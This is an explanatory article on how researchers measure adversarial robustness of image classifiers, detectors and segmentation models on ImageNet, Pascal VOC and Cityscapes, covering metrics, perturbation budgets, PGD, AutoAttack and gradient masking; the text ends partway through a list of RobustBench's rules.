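# Measuring adversarial vulnerability on ImageNet, Pascal VOC and Cityscapes

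## The three datasets, the three tasks and what an attack on them is

Adversarial vulnerability is a machine-learning model's tendency to fail on inputs that someone has deliberately and slightly altered. For image models, the alteration is a small change to the colour values, computed to make the model's output wrong and called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers measure the vulnerability by comparing a model's scores on a public set of labelled images before and after the images are altered. Much of this work uses three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. The collections are used for different tasks, so what counts as a wrong output differs among them.

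| Dataset | Task | Classes | Images for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | classification: name what the image shows | 1,000 | 50,000 (validation set) |
| Pascal VOC 2007 | detection: draw a box around each object and name it | 20 | 4,952 (test set) |
| Pascal VOC 2012 | segmentation: give every pixel a class | 21, with background | varying parts of the validation set |
| Cityscapes | segmentation | 19 | 500 (validation set) |

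### What is in the datasets

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by noun. Its builders took concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and searched the internet for pictures of each. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts. Attack evaluations use a much smaller part, which the organisers of a yearly competition fixed in 2012. It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (fifty per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels hidden, so researchers who want to score a model themselves use the validation images, and "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always means accuracy on those 50,000.

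Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows several things. Crowd workers confirmed the labels by vote, and when Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found 5 errors. The classes do not overlap, but some are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog. An attack that changes the prediction from one breed to another counts as a full success, though Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, call this a less interesting kind of error.

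The ImageNet task is nearly solved on unaltered photographs. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the competition's winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. Top-5 error is the share of images whose true label is missing from the model's five best guesses, and a trained human's is roughly 5%. The organisers retired the classification track after the 2017 competition. Two of the winners, AlexNet (2012, 16.4%) and GoogLeNet (2014, 6.7%), were also among the first models that researchers attacked.

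Pascal VOC (Visual Object Classes) is older and far smaller than ImageNet. It is named after PASCAL, an EU-funded research network, and its organisers ran a competition every year from 2005 to 2012. The twenty classes are person, six animals, seven vehicles and six household objects. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes how they built the 2007 edition. They used photographs from Flickr because people had not taken them with object recognition in mind, and annotators drew a box around every object of the twenty classes. The test set has 4,952 images and 12,032 objects, of which 4,528 are people and 206 are dining tables. Researchers still use this edition for detection because the organisers released the test boxes after the competition.

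For segmentation, researchers use the last edition, VOC 2012. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective on the years 2008 to 2012, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues report 2,913 training and validation images in which annotators also traced each object's outline. Each pixel belongs to one of the twenty object classes or to "background", making 21 classes, except in a narrow strip along the outlines that is labelled "void" and ignored in scoring. The test labels are also private here, so researchers run attacks on the validation images.

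Cityscapes is a dataset of street scenes, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues describe in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). They filmed in 50 cities, most of them German, from spring to autumn, with cameras mounted behind a car's windscreen, and deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. Annotators labelled 5,000 of the images pixel by pixel, which took more than an hour and a half per image. These 5,000 images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, again with hidden test labels. Of the 30 labelled classes, 19 count towards the score; most of the others are too rare. Each image measures 2048 by 1024 pixels and shows on average 7 people and 12 vehicles. When two annotators independently labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, so the reference labels are not exact.

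### Outputs and scores

An ImageNet classifier gives each image 1,000 scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Accuracy is the share of images whose predicted class matches the label. If a model classifies 8 of 10 images correctly, and only 3 are still correct after all 10 are attacked, its clean accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 30%.

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. To score the list, the evaluator uses intersection over union (IoU) to decide which boxes are correct. IoU is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. At 40 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.43. The VOC rules require an IoU above 0.5, a threshold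 that Everingham and colleagues deliberately set low because hand-drawn boxes are not exact. A second box on an object that the detector has already found counts as an error.

The evaluator then takes one class at a time and ranks all its boxes, over the whole test set, by confidence. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects those boxes have found. Suppose the test set contains two dogs and the detector returns three "dog" boxes, which are correct, wrong and correct in order of confidence. Precision after each box is 1, 1/2 and 2/3, and recall is 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Average precision is the average, over all levels of recall, of the best precision available at that recall or a higher one. In this example, the best precision is 1 over the first half of the recall range and 2/3 over the second half,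 so the average precision is 0.83. If "cat", the only other class, has an average precision of 0.50, the mean over the two classes, called the mean average precision, is 0.67. Researchers write it mAP@50, where 50 refers to the overlap threshold.

Until 2009 the Pascal organisers calculated average precision from the precision at eleven fixed recall levels (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1), and from 2010 they used every point of the precision-recall curve. The three dog boxes score 0.85 under the old rule and 0.83 under the new one, so two papers can report slightly different mAP for identical boxes.

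mAP weights all classes equally, so the 4,528 people in the 2007 test set together count for as much as the 206 dining tables. An attacker can lower the score by making correct boxes disappear, shifting them, changing their class, or adding false boxes with high confidence that push the correct ones down the ranking. A reader can't tell from the mAP alone which of these happened.

A segmentation model outputs one class for every pixel. Its score reuses the idea of intersection over union, now counted in pixels for each class:

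$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, $FP$ the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and $FN$ the number of pixels in the class that it misses. The mIoU is the mean IoU over classes. In an image with 20 dog pixels and 80 background pixels, a model that marks 20 pixels as dog, 15 of them correctly, has an IoU of 15/(15+5+5) = 0.60 for dog and 75/(75+5+5) = 0.88 for background. Its mIoU is 0.74, although it labels 90% of the pixels correctly. A model that labels every pixel as background would still get 80% of the pixels right, but its mIoU would be 0.40.

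In 2007 the VOC organisers scored each class by the share of its own pixels that a model labelled correctly. A model could get a perfect score on "car" by labelling every pixel in the image as car, so they switched to IoU the following year. Cityscapes also uses IoU, with the pixel counts pooled over the whole test set. Some attack studies instead compute it for each image and then average, which can give a different number. Cordts and colleagues note that pooling biases the score towards objects that fill a large part of the image. A lorry close to the camera can outweigh many distant ones, and an attack that erased only small, far-off pedestrians would lower mIoU very little.

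### What an attack is

An attack needs a limit, because anyone can defeat a model by replacing the image with a different one. In the first attacks, described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network output it, while keeping all colour values in the valid range. Most benchmarks instead fix a perturbation budget, written ε, and measure how much damage an attacker can do within it. The budget is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model.

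Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation δ, which lists the change to each colour value on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every colour value in the image by up to 4 of the 255 brightness levels. If every value moves by the same amount, the ℓ2 norm grows with the size of the image while the ℓ∞ norm stays the same, so an ℓ2 budget is hard to interpret without the resolution. For example, moving every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1 on a classifier input of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, and about 39 on a full Cityscapes image, which has some 6.3 million.

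Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for ℓ∞ in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer when no value moves by more than that. This argument covers only the smallest budgets. For 4/255 or 8/255, one has to argue instead that people still see the same object.

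Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes work by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm stays at ε however large the image is, but its effect grows with n. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its shifts mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hold that they are linear enough for the same reasoning to apply, and they used it to build the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This attack computes the gradient, which gives the direction that increases the model's error for each colour value, and moves every value by ε in that direction in a single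 step.

One step is often too crude. Akhtar and Mian cite a test on ImageNet in which FGSM produced an error rate of around 63 to 69% for budgets anywhere from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Sixteen times the room bought the attacker next to nothing. The usual remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, which is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update is

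$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label and θ the model's weights. The loss $L$ grows as the output moves away from the correct label, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the image. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so each step moves every colour value up or down by exactly the step size α, or leaves it unchanged where the gradient is zero. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget. For ℓ∞, this means clipping. With a budget of 4 levels and a step of 1, a colour value that starts at 100 can rise to 104 in four steps, and if the next step would take it to 105, clipping returns it to 104. Implementations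 also clip to the valid range of brightness.

The formula applies to all three tasks, with a different loss $L$ for each. A classifier's loss is computed for one label, a segmentation model's is summed over all the pixels, and a detector's is summed over many candidate boxes. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong output, and so replaces $y$ with that output and takes steps that lower the loss.

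PGD often starts at a random point within the budget, and careful evaluators run it from several. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from plain networks and networks trained with their own method, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contain very small images. The finding may not hold for a model whose design makes gradients uninformative. On ImageNet, many evaluators now use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks, instead of a single PGD run.

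PGD needs the model's gradient, and computing the gradient requires the weights. An attack with this full access is called a white-box attack. An attacker without it can compute the perturbation on another model and hope it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks are usually weaker, but they are closer to what an outsider could do against a system whose weights are secret.

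The search for a bad perturbation also serves as a defence. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem,

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

in which the inner maximisation finds, for each training image, the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make that loss small on average. In practice PGD does the inner part, so the model learns from attacked images, and the gain in robustness tends to cost some clean accuracy.

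### How the datasets came into use

ImageNet and Pascal VOC were built before the first attacks on image networks, to compare recognition methods on ordinary photographs. Cityscapes was released in 2016, after the first attacks, to compare methods for labelling street scenes. Szegedy and colleagues first used ImageNet to study attacks in 2013, when they attacked AlexNet. They found a hard-to-see perturbation for every image they tried, with an average root-mean-square size of 0.0065 over 64 examples, or less than two brightness levels. They also coined the term "adversarial examples" and found that many such images fooled networks with a different design or different training data. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated FGSM on GoogLeNet with a budget of 0.007.

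Attacks on detection and segmentation followed in 2017. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) observed that both tasks classify many targets in one image, pixels in segmentation and candidate boxes in detection, and wrote an algorithm, DAG, that attacks all the targets together. On the VOC 2007 test set, it cut the mAP of their best detector from 72.07% to 3.36%. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, which kept their size but destroyed their pattern, mAP was 71.97%, so the damage comes from the pattern. The damage also depends heavily on which detector is attacked. Perturbations computed on one detector cut mAP from 61.07% to 22.15% on a second detector with the same backbone (the network that extracts its features), but only from 69.14% to 66.01% on a detector with a different backbone.

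Two other groups attacked segmentation models on Cityscapes at about the same time. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, then tested a range of segmentation models against the same attacks on both VOC and Cityscapes. They used 346 VOC validation images, compared with Xie and colleagues' 736, and all 500 from Cityscapes. They shrank the Cityscapes images to 1024 by 512 pixels because some models ran out of memory at full size. Their perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 32 brightness levels, and they estimated that changes become visible at about 4.

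Under one-step FGSM at the largest budget, the model PSPNet kept 27.9% of its clean IoU on VOC and 2.5% on Cityscapes, a difference that testing on a single dataset would have hidden. Arnab and colleagues guessed that the data was responsible, perhaps because the street scenes in Cityscapes vary less than the Flickr photographs in VOC.

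## Fixing the rules before the attack: budget, resolution and test images

The VOC and Cityscapes images that Arnab and colleagues compared differ in size as well as content. Even after being shrunk, a Cityscapes image has nearly three times as many pixels as a typical 500 by 375 VOC photograph, and the attacker may change all of them.

Image size is one of several things an evaluator has to settle before running an attack. The others are the norm and the budget, what the attacker knows and wants, which images to use, and which of their pixels count. Common settings look like this:

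| Task | Input size | Budget | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 224×224 | ℓ∞ 4/255, sometimes also ℓ2 2 | 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images |
| VOC detection | often 300×300 | ℓ∞ or ℓ2, no agreed value | 4,952 (2007 test set) |
| VOC segmentation, ordinary model | 473×473 | ℓ∞ 0.25/255 to 1/255 | validation set |
| VOC segmentation, adversarially trained model | 473×473 or larger | ℓ∞ 4/255 to 12/255, usually 8/255 | validation set |
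| Cityscapes segmentation | 1024×512 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 500 (validation set) |

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used the ImageNet settings, with 5,000 images selected by the public leaderboard RobustBench. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) used the VOC segmentation budgets. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) used the Cityscapes settings. Detection has no comparable convention. The 300 by 300 input comes from SSD300, a small detector that resizes every photograph to that size.

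### Norm and budget

The main argument for ℓ∞ is that most earlier work uses it, so results are easier to compare. An ℓ∞ budget also rules out conspicuous spots, whereas an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, the attacker can turn three black pixels white, because that changes nine colour values from 0 to 1 and √9 = 3.

The choice of norm can change which model appears more robust. Singh and colleagues trained a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and a vision transformer (ViT-B) to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, for the same number of epochs. Under ℓ∞ attack, the convolutional network had slightly higher robust accuracy, at 56.1% against 54.7%. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2, which was not used in training, the transformer had the higher robust accuracy, at 56.3% against 49.1%. An evaluator who has no particular attacker in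 mind should report results under both norms.

The size of the budget depends partly on what people can see, and researchers disagree about that. Arnab and colleagues put the threshold at about 4 brightness levels, while Singh and colleagues think perturbations larger than 4/255 may still be imperceptible on ImageNet.

A budget also has to suit the model, or the score will be near its ceiling or at zero. Croce and colleagues attacked two segmentation models of the same design on VOC, one trained normally and one adversarially. They used an ensemble of three attacks and recorded these mIoU scores, in percent:

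| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 77.2 | 75.9 |
| 0.25/255 | 36.9 | – |
| 0.5/255 | 8.6 | – |
| 1/255 | 0.6 | – |
| 4/255 | – | 64.9 |
| 8/255 | – | 34.6 |
| 12/255 | – | 5.5 |

No single budget gives an informative score for both models. The ordinary model has already collapsed at 1/255, while the other keeps most of its mIoU at 4/255. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, had this problem when it attacked segmentation models, most of them trained normally, at the usual 8/255. Almost all failed so completely that the scores could not show which were more robust.

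Small differences between scores near zero can also mislead. In the same benchmark, Mask2Former seemed marginally more robust than its rivals after 20 attack steps at 8/255. The benchmark's team then ran 40 steps at 2/255 on ADE20K, another segmentation dataset, and Mask2Former kept 0.35% mIoU against SegFormer's 3.8%. They concluded that Mask2Former was harder to attack, not more robust. Since they changed the budget and the number of steps together, the test doesn't show which change reversed the ranking. It's safer to run several budgets and report the whole curve.

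An attack with a budget of 0.25/255 works only on values fed directly into the network. It changes each value by at most a quarter of a brightness level, so if the attacker saves the result as an ordinary image file of the same size, rounding restores the original. Such an attack is still useful for ranking fragile models, but it is weak evidence of what someone could do by uploading a picture.

### What the attacker knows and wants

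Most of these evaluations are white-box. The usual reason, which *SemSegBench & DetecBench* also gives, is that an attacker with full access approximates the worst case. Black-box attacks do not use gradients, and *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) describes them as optimising the perturbation in a randomised way. An evaluator with the weights may still want to run one, because some defences make the gradient uninformative without making the model more robust. Croce and colleagues warn that their ensemble, which contains only gradient attacks, can overestimate the robustness of such defences.

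An attacker with access to the weights may not know the correct labels, which PGD in its usual form needs. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, instead computed their attacks from the model's own predictions, which any attacker with access to the model can obtain. Where a prediction was already wrong, pushing the model away from it may push the model towards the right answer.

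Information can also leak from the test set. One of Croce and colleagues' attacks targets mIoU and gives more weight to pixels of rare classes, so it requires a pixel count for each class. They took these counts from the training images to avoid using anything from the test set.

As for the goal, untargeted attacks are the normal choice for benchmarks. Any wrong answer counts, which makes the attacker's task easier and brings the score closer to the worst case. A targeted attack says more about a particular harm, such as a car that the model labels as road. In segmentation the attacker may also want to leave the rest of the output intact. Nakka and Salzmann write this goal as

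$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{j:\,F_j=1} J\big(y^{t}_j,\, f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big)\;+\sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\big(y^{\text{pred}}_j,\, f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $f(\cdot)_j$ is the model's output at pixel $j$, and $J$ is a loss that is small when the output agrees with the given label. The mask $F$ marks the pixels to fool. The first sum moves the predictions at those pixels towards the attacker's target labels $y^t$, and the second keeps the predictions at all other pixels close to the original ones, $y^{\text{pred}}$. The mask $M$ is 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere. In an ordinary benchmark, $M$ is 1 everywhere. Nakka and Salzmann studied the case where the two masks do not overlap, so that the attacker, for example, fools the model about a car without changing the car's pixels.

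The attack's goal also affects the choice of images. Nakka and Salzmann used all 500 Cityscapes validation images for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, they used only the 150 in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the picture, because they thought results on very small objects might not be representative. This is a reasonable way to study the attack, but the scores don't measure its effect on distant traffic.

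### The same ε at different resolutions

If an image has $d$ colour values and none changes by more than ε, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is at most ε√d. At 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388, so the ℓ2 norm of 6.1 given earlier for a budget of 4/255 is 0.0157 × 388.

Conversely, dividing an ℓ2 norm by √d gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per colour value. An ℓ2 budget of 3 at this size gives 3/388 = 0.0077, or 2.0 of the 255 brightness levels.

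| Image size | Colour values | Largest ℓ2 change under ℓ∞ 4/255 | Root-mean-square change under ℓ2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 6.1 | 2.0 levels |
| 300×300 | 270,000 | 8.2 | 1.5 levels |
| 1024×512 | 1,572,864 | 19.7 | 0.6 levels |

The same ε is a different test at each resolution. An ℓ2 budget of 3 allows less than a third as much change per value on the Cityscapes image as on the ImageNet one. An ℓ∞ budget allows the same change per value on both, but the Cityscapes attacker has about ten times as many values to change. A table of results should give the image size next to ε.

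It also matters whether the budget applies before or after resizing. An evaluator might shrink a full Cityscapes image from 2048 by 1024 pixels to 1024 by 512 by averaging each block of four pixels. To produce a given perturbation in the small image, an attacker working on the original can copy each change into all four pixels of the block. The ℓ∞ norm stays the same, but the ℓ2 norm doubles, from 19.7 to 39.3 if every value changes by 4/255. Evaluators usually resize first and attack the result, so their budget limits changes to the model's input, not to the original photograph.

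None of this arithmetic can tell whether a larger image makes a model easier to fool. Singh and colleagues measured it on ImageNet. They took their ConvNeXt-B, which they had trained only on images of 224 by 224, and fed it the same test photographs at other sizes without retraining. The attack was AutoAttack, and the scores are percentages of images classified correctly:

| ℓ∞ budget | 192×192 | 224×224 | 256×256 | 288×288 | 320×320 |
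|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

The result surprised them because a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change at a fixed ℓ∞ budget. But the model also classifies better at somewhat higher resolution, and up to a point this gain outweighs the attacker's. At 8/255 the attacker's gain becomes the larger one at a lower resolution, and going from 224 to 320 pixels lowers accuracy under attack by 2.5 points. Two papers could report 53% and 57% for the same weights and ε of 4/255 because one used 192 pixels and the other 256.

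Singh and colleagues first picked the best resolution for each of eight adversarially trained classifiers, which favours finding a gain. At that resolution, all eight had higher robust accuracy than at 224 pixels, by between 0.2 and 2.2 points. Detectors and segmentation models might behave differently, because small objects disappear when the image shrinks.

When image size changes, an ℓ2 budget ε can either stay fixed or scale with the image. If ε stays fixed, the average change per value falls as the image grows, which makes the test easier for the model. If ε grows with √d, where d is the number of values in the image, the average stays constant, but the attacker can change a single pixel more or alter more pixels completely. Singh and colleagues scaled the budget, from 2 at 224 pixels to about 2.9 at 320. With this scaling, higher resolution improved robust accuracy only marginally.

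A budget given without a unit is also hard to interpret. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports that segmentation models resist ℓ2 attacks somewhat better than ℓ∞ attacks, and gives the ℓ2 budget as 64, with no unit, though two of its captions say 8/255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 64 would allow a root-mean-square change of 13 brightness levels on a 1024 by 512 image. If 64 means 64/255, the change would be 0.05 levels. The second reading seems more likely, because the benchmark's example settings write the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 as 8. In that case, the models may have resisted ℓ2 attacks better only because the perturbations were far smaller than in the ℓ∞ attacks.

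### Which images, and which parts of them

Attacks take a lot of computation, so evaluators often use a subset of the images. Nakka and Salzmann used 250 random VOC images because attacking more would have taken too much computation, and Singh and colleagues used only 1,000 ImageNet images for some of their resolution tests. Smaller subsets increase sampling error. For a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points with 50,000 images, 1.4 with 5,000, 3.1 with 1,000 and 6.2 with 250. Two versions of Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B score 56.14% and 56.28% on the 5,000 images, a difference of seven images. Comparing two models on the same images removes some of the noise, but a gap this small is still not evidence that one is more robust.

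In segmentation, the number of test images still matters most, even though each image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, because pixels in the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together.

Even with the same images, preparation varies. Halmosi and colleagues compared the procedures behind several published VOC results and had to read the code for some details, because the papers left them out. They found three approaches:

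- Croce and colleagues resize each photograph to 512 by 512 pixels, cut out the central 473 by 473 and attack only that. The crop discards about 15% of the pixels, all of them at the edges.
- Two earlier groups, whose adversarially trained models are often cited, attack overlapping tiles one by one and average the predictions where the tiles overlap. The averaging makes the output more accurate.
- Halmosi and colleagues themselves scale the photograph to 512 pixels, keep its proportions and attack all of it.

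The paper's description of the resizing is not quite consistent either. In the main text, the longer side becomes 512 pixels, but in the supplement it is the shorter side. For a 500 by 375 photograph, setting the shorter side to 512 gives 1.8 times as many pixels as setting the longer side to 512.

These differences affect the scores. Croce and colleagues report a clean mIoU of 76.6% for the larger of their two robust VOC models, but Halmosi and colleagues downloaded the model and measured 73.5%. Neither measurement involves an attack, so the three-point gap comes from how the images were handled, and Halmosi and colleagues could reproduce published values when they copied the original procedures. At 8/255 the scores are 36.4% and 32.7%, but Halmosi and colleagues also used more attacks there, so the effects of image handling and the extra attacks are hard to separate.

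The groups that use tiles also average the model's predictions on each photograph and its mirror image, but only for unattacked images. This raises the clean score considerably, so part of the drop from clean to attacked mIoU comes from the averaging rather than the attack. An evaluator should process clean and attacked images the same way.

The papers agree more on Cityscapes. Arnab and colleagues, Nakka and Salzmann, and Halmosi and colleagues all halve the images to 1024 by 512 pixels. This shrinks a pedestrian 20 pixels tall to 10 pixels before the attack starts.

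The last decision is which pixels count. On VOC, some researchers leave the background class out of training and scoring. Croce and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to restrict the perturbation to the objects and that a model should be robust on every pixel, so they include background as a class. Background makes up about three quarters of VOC's pixels, so the choice affects the result considerably. Halmosi and colleagues measured the larger robust model's pixel accuracy under attack at 70.6% with background and 55.5% without it.

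Cityscapes has no such catch-all class. Its "void" pixels are those outside the 19 scored classes, and Halmosi and colleagues mask them out of both the attack's loss and the score. They call the different treatment of the two datasets slightly inconsistent but keep it so that their numbers remain comparable with earlier work. The attacker can still alter the void pixels to mislead the model about the road next to them.

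## Measuring a classifier on ImageNet

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., *RobustBench*, 2021). Evaluators therefore run attacks and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the model misclassify more images. A weak attack gives a fragile model a high score, and most of the effort in measuring a classifier goes into preventing this.

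### AutoAttack

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, now the standard attack on ImageNet classifiers. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator has nothing to tune.

AutoAttack starts with APGD-CE, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In ordinary PGD the evaluator chooses the step size, and a bad choice weakens the attack. Steps that are too large repeatedly overshoot the best perturbation, while steps that are too small barely change the image before the attack ends. APGD starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the image with the highest loss so far. "CE" stands for cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the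 probability that the model assigns to the correct label.

APGD-DLR takes steps in the same way but uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. Logits are the classifier's 1,000 raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities. In its basic form the loss is

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5−3)/(5−1) = −0.5. It rises above zero once another class overtakes the correct one.

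The division makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits. Suppose a developer multiplies all logits by 100. No prediction changes, and the DLR loss stays at −0.5. But the probabilities of the two wrong classes fall to about e⁻²⁰⁰ and e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero, and an attack that follows it never leaves the starting point. AutoAttack's standard version uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards several likely wrong classes, one at a time.

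FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. Square Attack needs no gradient. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image, queries the model for its scores, and keeps a change if the scores move towards an error.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, and each attack gets only the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. Croce and colleagues give a small example in RobustBench's documentation, with 50 CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 8/255 and only the two APGD attacks. The model classifies 46 of the unaltered images correctly. APGD-CE makes it misclassify 19 of them, and APGD-DLR makes it misclassify one of the remaining 27. The model therefore still classifies 26 of the 50 correctly, a robust accuracy of 52%. An ordinary PGD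 run on the same images left 29 correctly classified.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, because a single successful perturbation proves that the model isn't robust on that image. Croce and Hein found models on which one attack failed badly while another worked well. They also found attacks that had similar success rates on a model but broke different images. If one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks images 3 to 6, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but the correct figure is at most 40%. Averaging over the attacks, as the earlier benchmark DEEPSEC did, would also give 60%.

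For ordinary adversarially trained models, AutoAttack gives only moderately lower scores than a long PGD run. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists both scores for four such ImageNet classifiers at 4/255. The AutoAttack scores were 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower and put the models in the same order. AutoAttack is also slow. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 5.4 hours for 1,000 images on one large classifier, using an H100 chip. At that rate, the usual 5,000 images would take about 27 hours. PGD is therefore good enough for checking progress during development, but its scores can be badly wrong for defences that interfere with the gradient.

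### Gradient masking and the rules of RobustBench

A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the perturbations that fool the model. For example, suppose a developer rounds every colour value in the input to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to find a perturbation. But a small change to a value near a rounding threshold can shift it by a whole level, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can exploit this. An evaluator who relies on PGD would miss such attacks and conclude that none succeed.

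Many early defences had this weakness. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested eight ImageNet models, including some protected by rounding, JPEG compression, or random resizing and padding. They ran attacks with different levels of access to each model and found that adversarially trained models were the most robust.

Breaking a defence that masks gradients usually requires an adaptive attack, which is one written for that defence. Two techniques are common. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the model normally to get its output, but replaces the component that masks gradients with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If that component rounds its input, the substitute can be a function that returns its input unchanged. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles defences that use randomness by averaging the gradient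 over many random draws.

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two evaluators may write different ones. RobustBench is meant to compare many models with a single procedure, so Croce and colleagues accept only models on which they expect AutoAttack to be reliable. They have three rules:

- The gradient with respect to the input must not be zero in general. This excludes rounding. Black-box attacks still work on such models, but less well than gradient attacks do on others, and BPDA needs a suitable substitute for each defence.
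- The model must always give the same output for the same image. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and EOT does not always solve the problem. A random model may also be right on one run and wrong on the next, so robust accuracy itself needs a new definition. This rule shuts out randomised smoothing too, which uses noise to obtain provable guarantees.
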